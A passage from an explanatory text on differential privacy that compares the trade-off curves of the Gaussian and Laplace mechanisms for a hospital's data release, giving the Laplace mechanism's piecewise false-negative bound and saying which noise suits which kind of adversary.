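For the Gaussian mechanism, μ = 0.50 is the complete guarantee, and a reader can calculate the limit at any other baseline from it. The regret for the Laplace mechanism is well above 0.01, so the hospital should publish the full curve. Its lowest false negative rate at a false positive rate of α is

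- 1 − 2.03α, if α is below 0.25
- 0.123/α, if α is between 0.25 and 0.5
- 0.493(1 − α), if α is above 0.5.

The Laplace mechanism looks much safer when compared by ε alone, but the Gaussian mechanism looks much safer when compared by μ alone. The curves cross at false positive rates of about 13% and 73%, and the Gaussian mechanism protects better between those rates. Laplace noise is the better choice if the hospital fears a blackmailer who approaches only patients he is nearly sure about, and Gaussian noise is better if it fears an insurer who would turn away a quarter of healthy applicants to avoid some of the ill ones.
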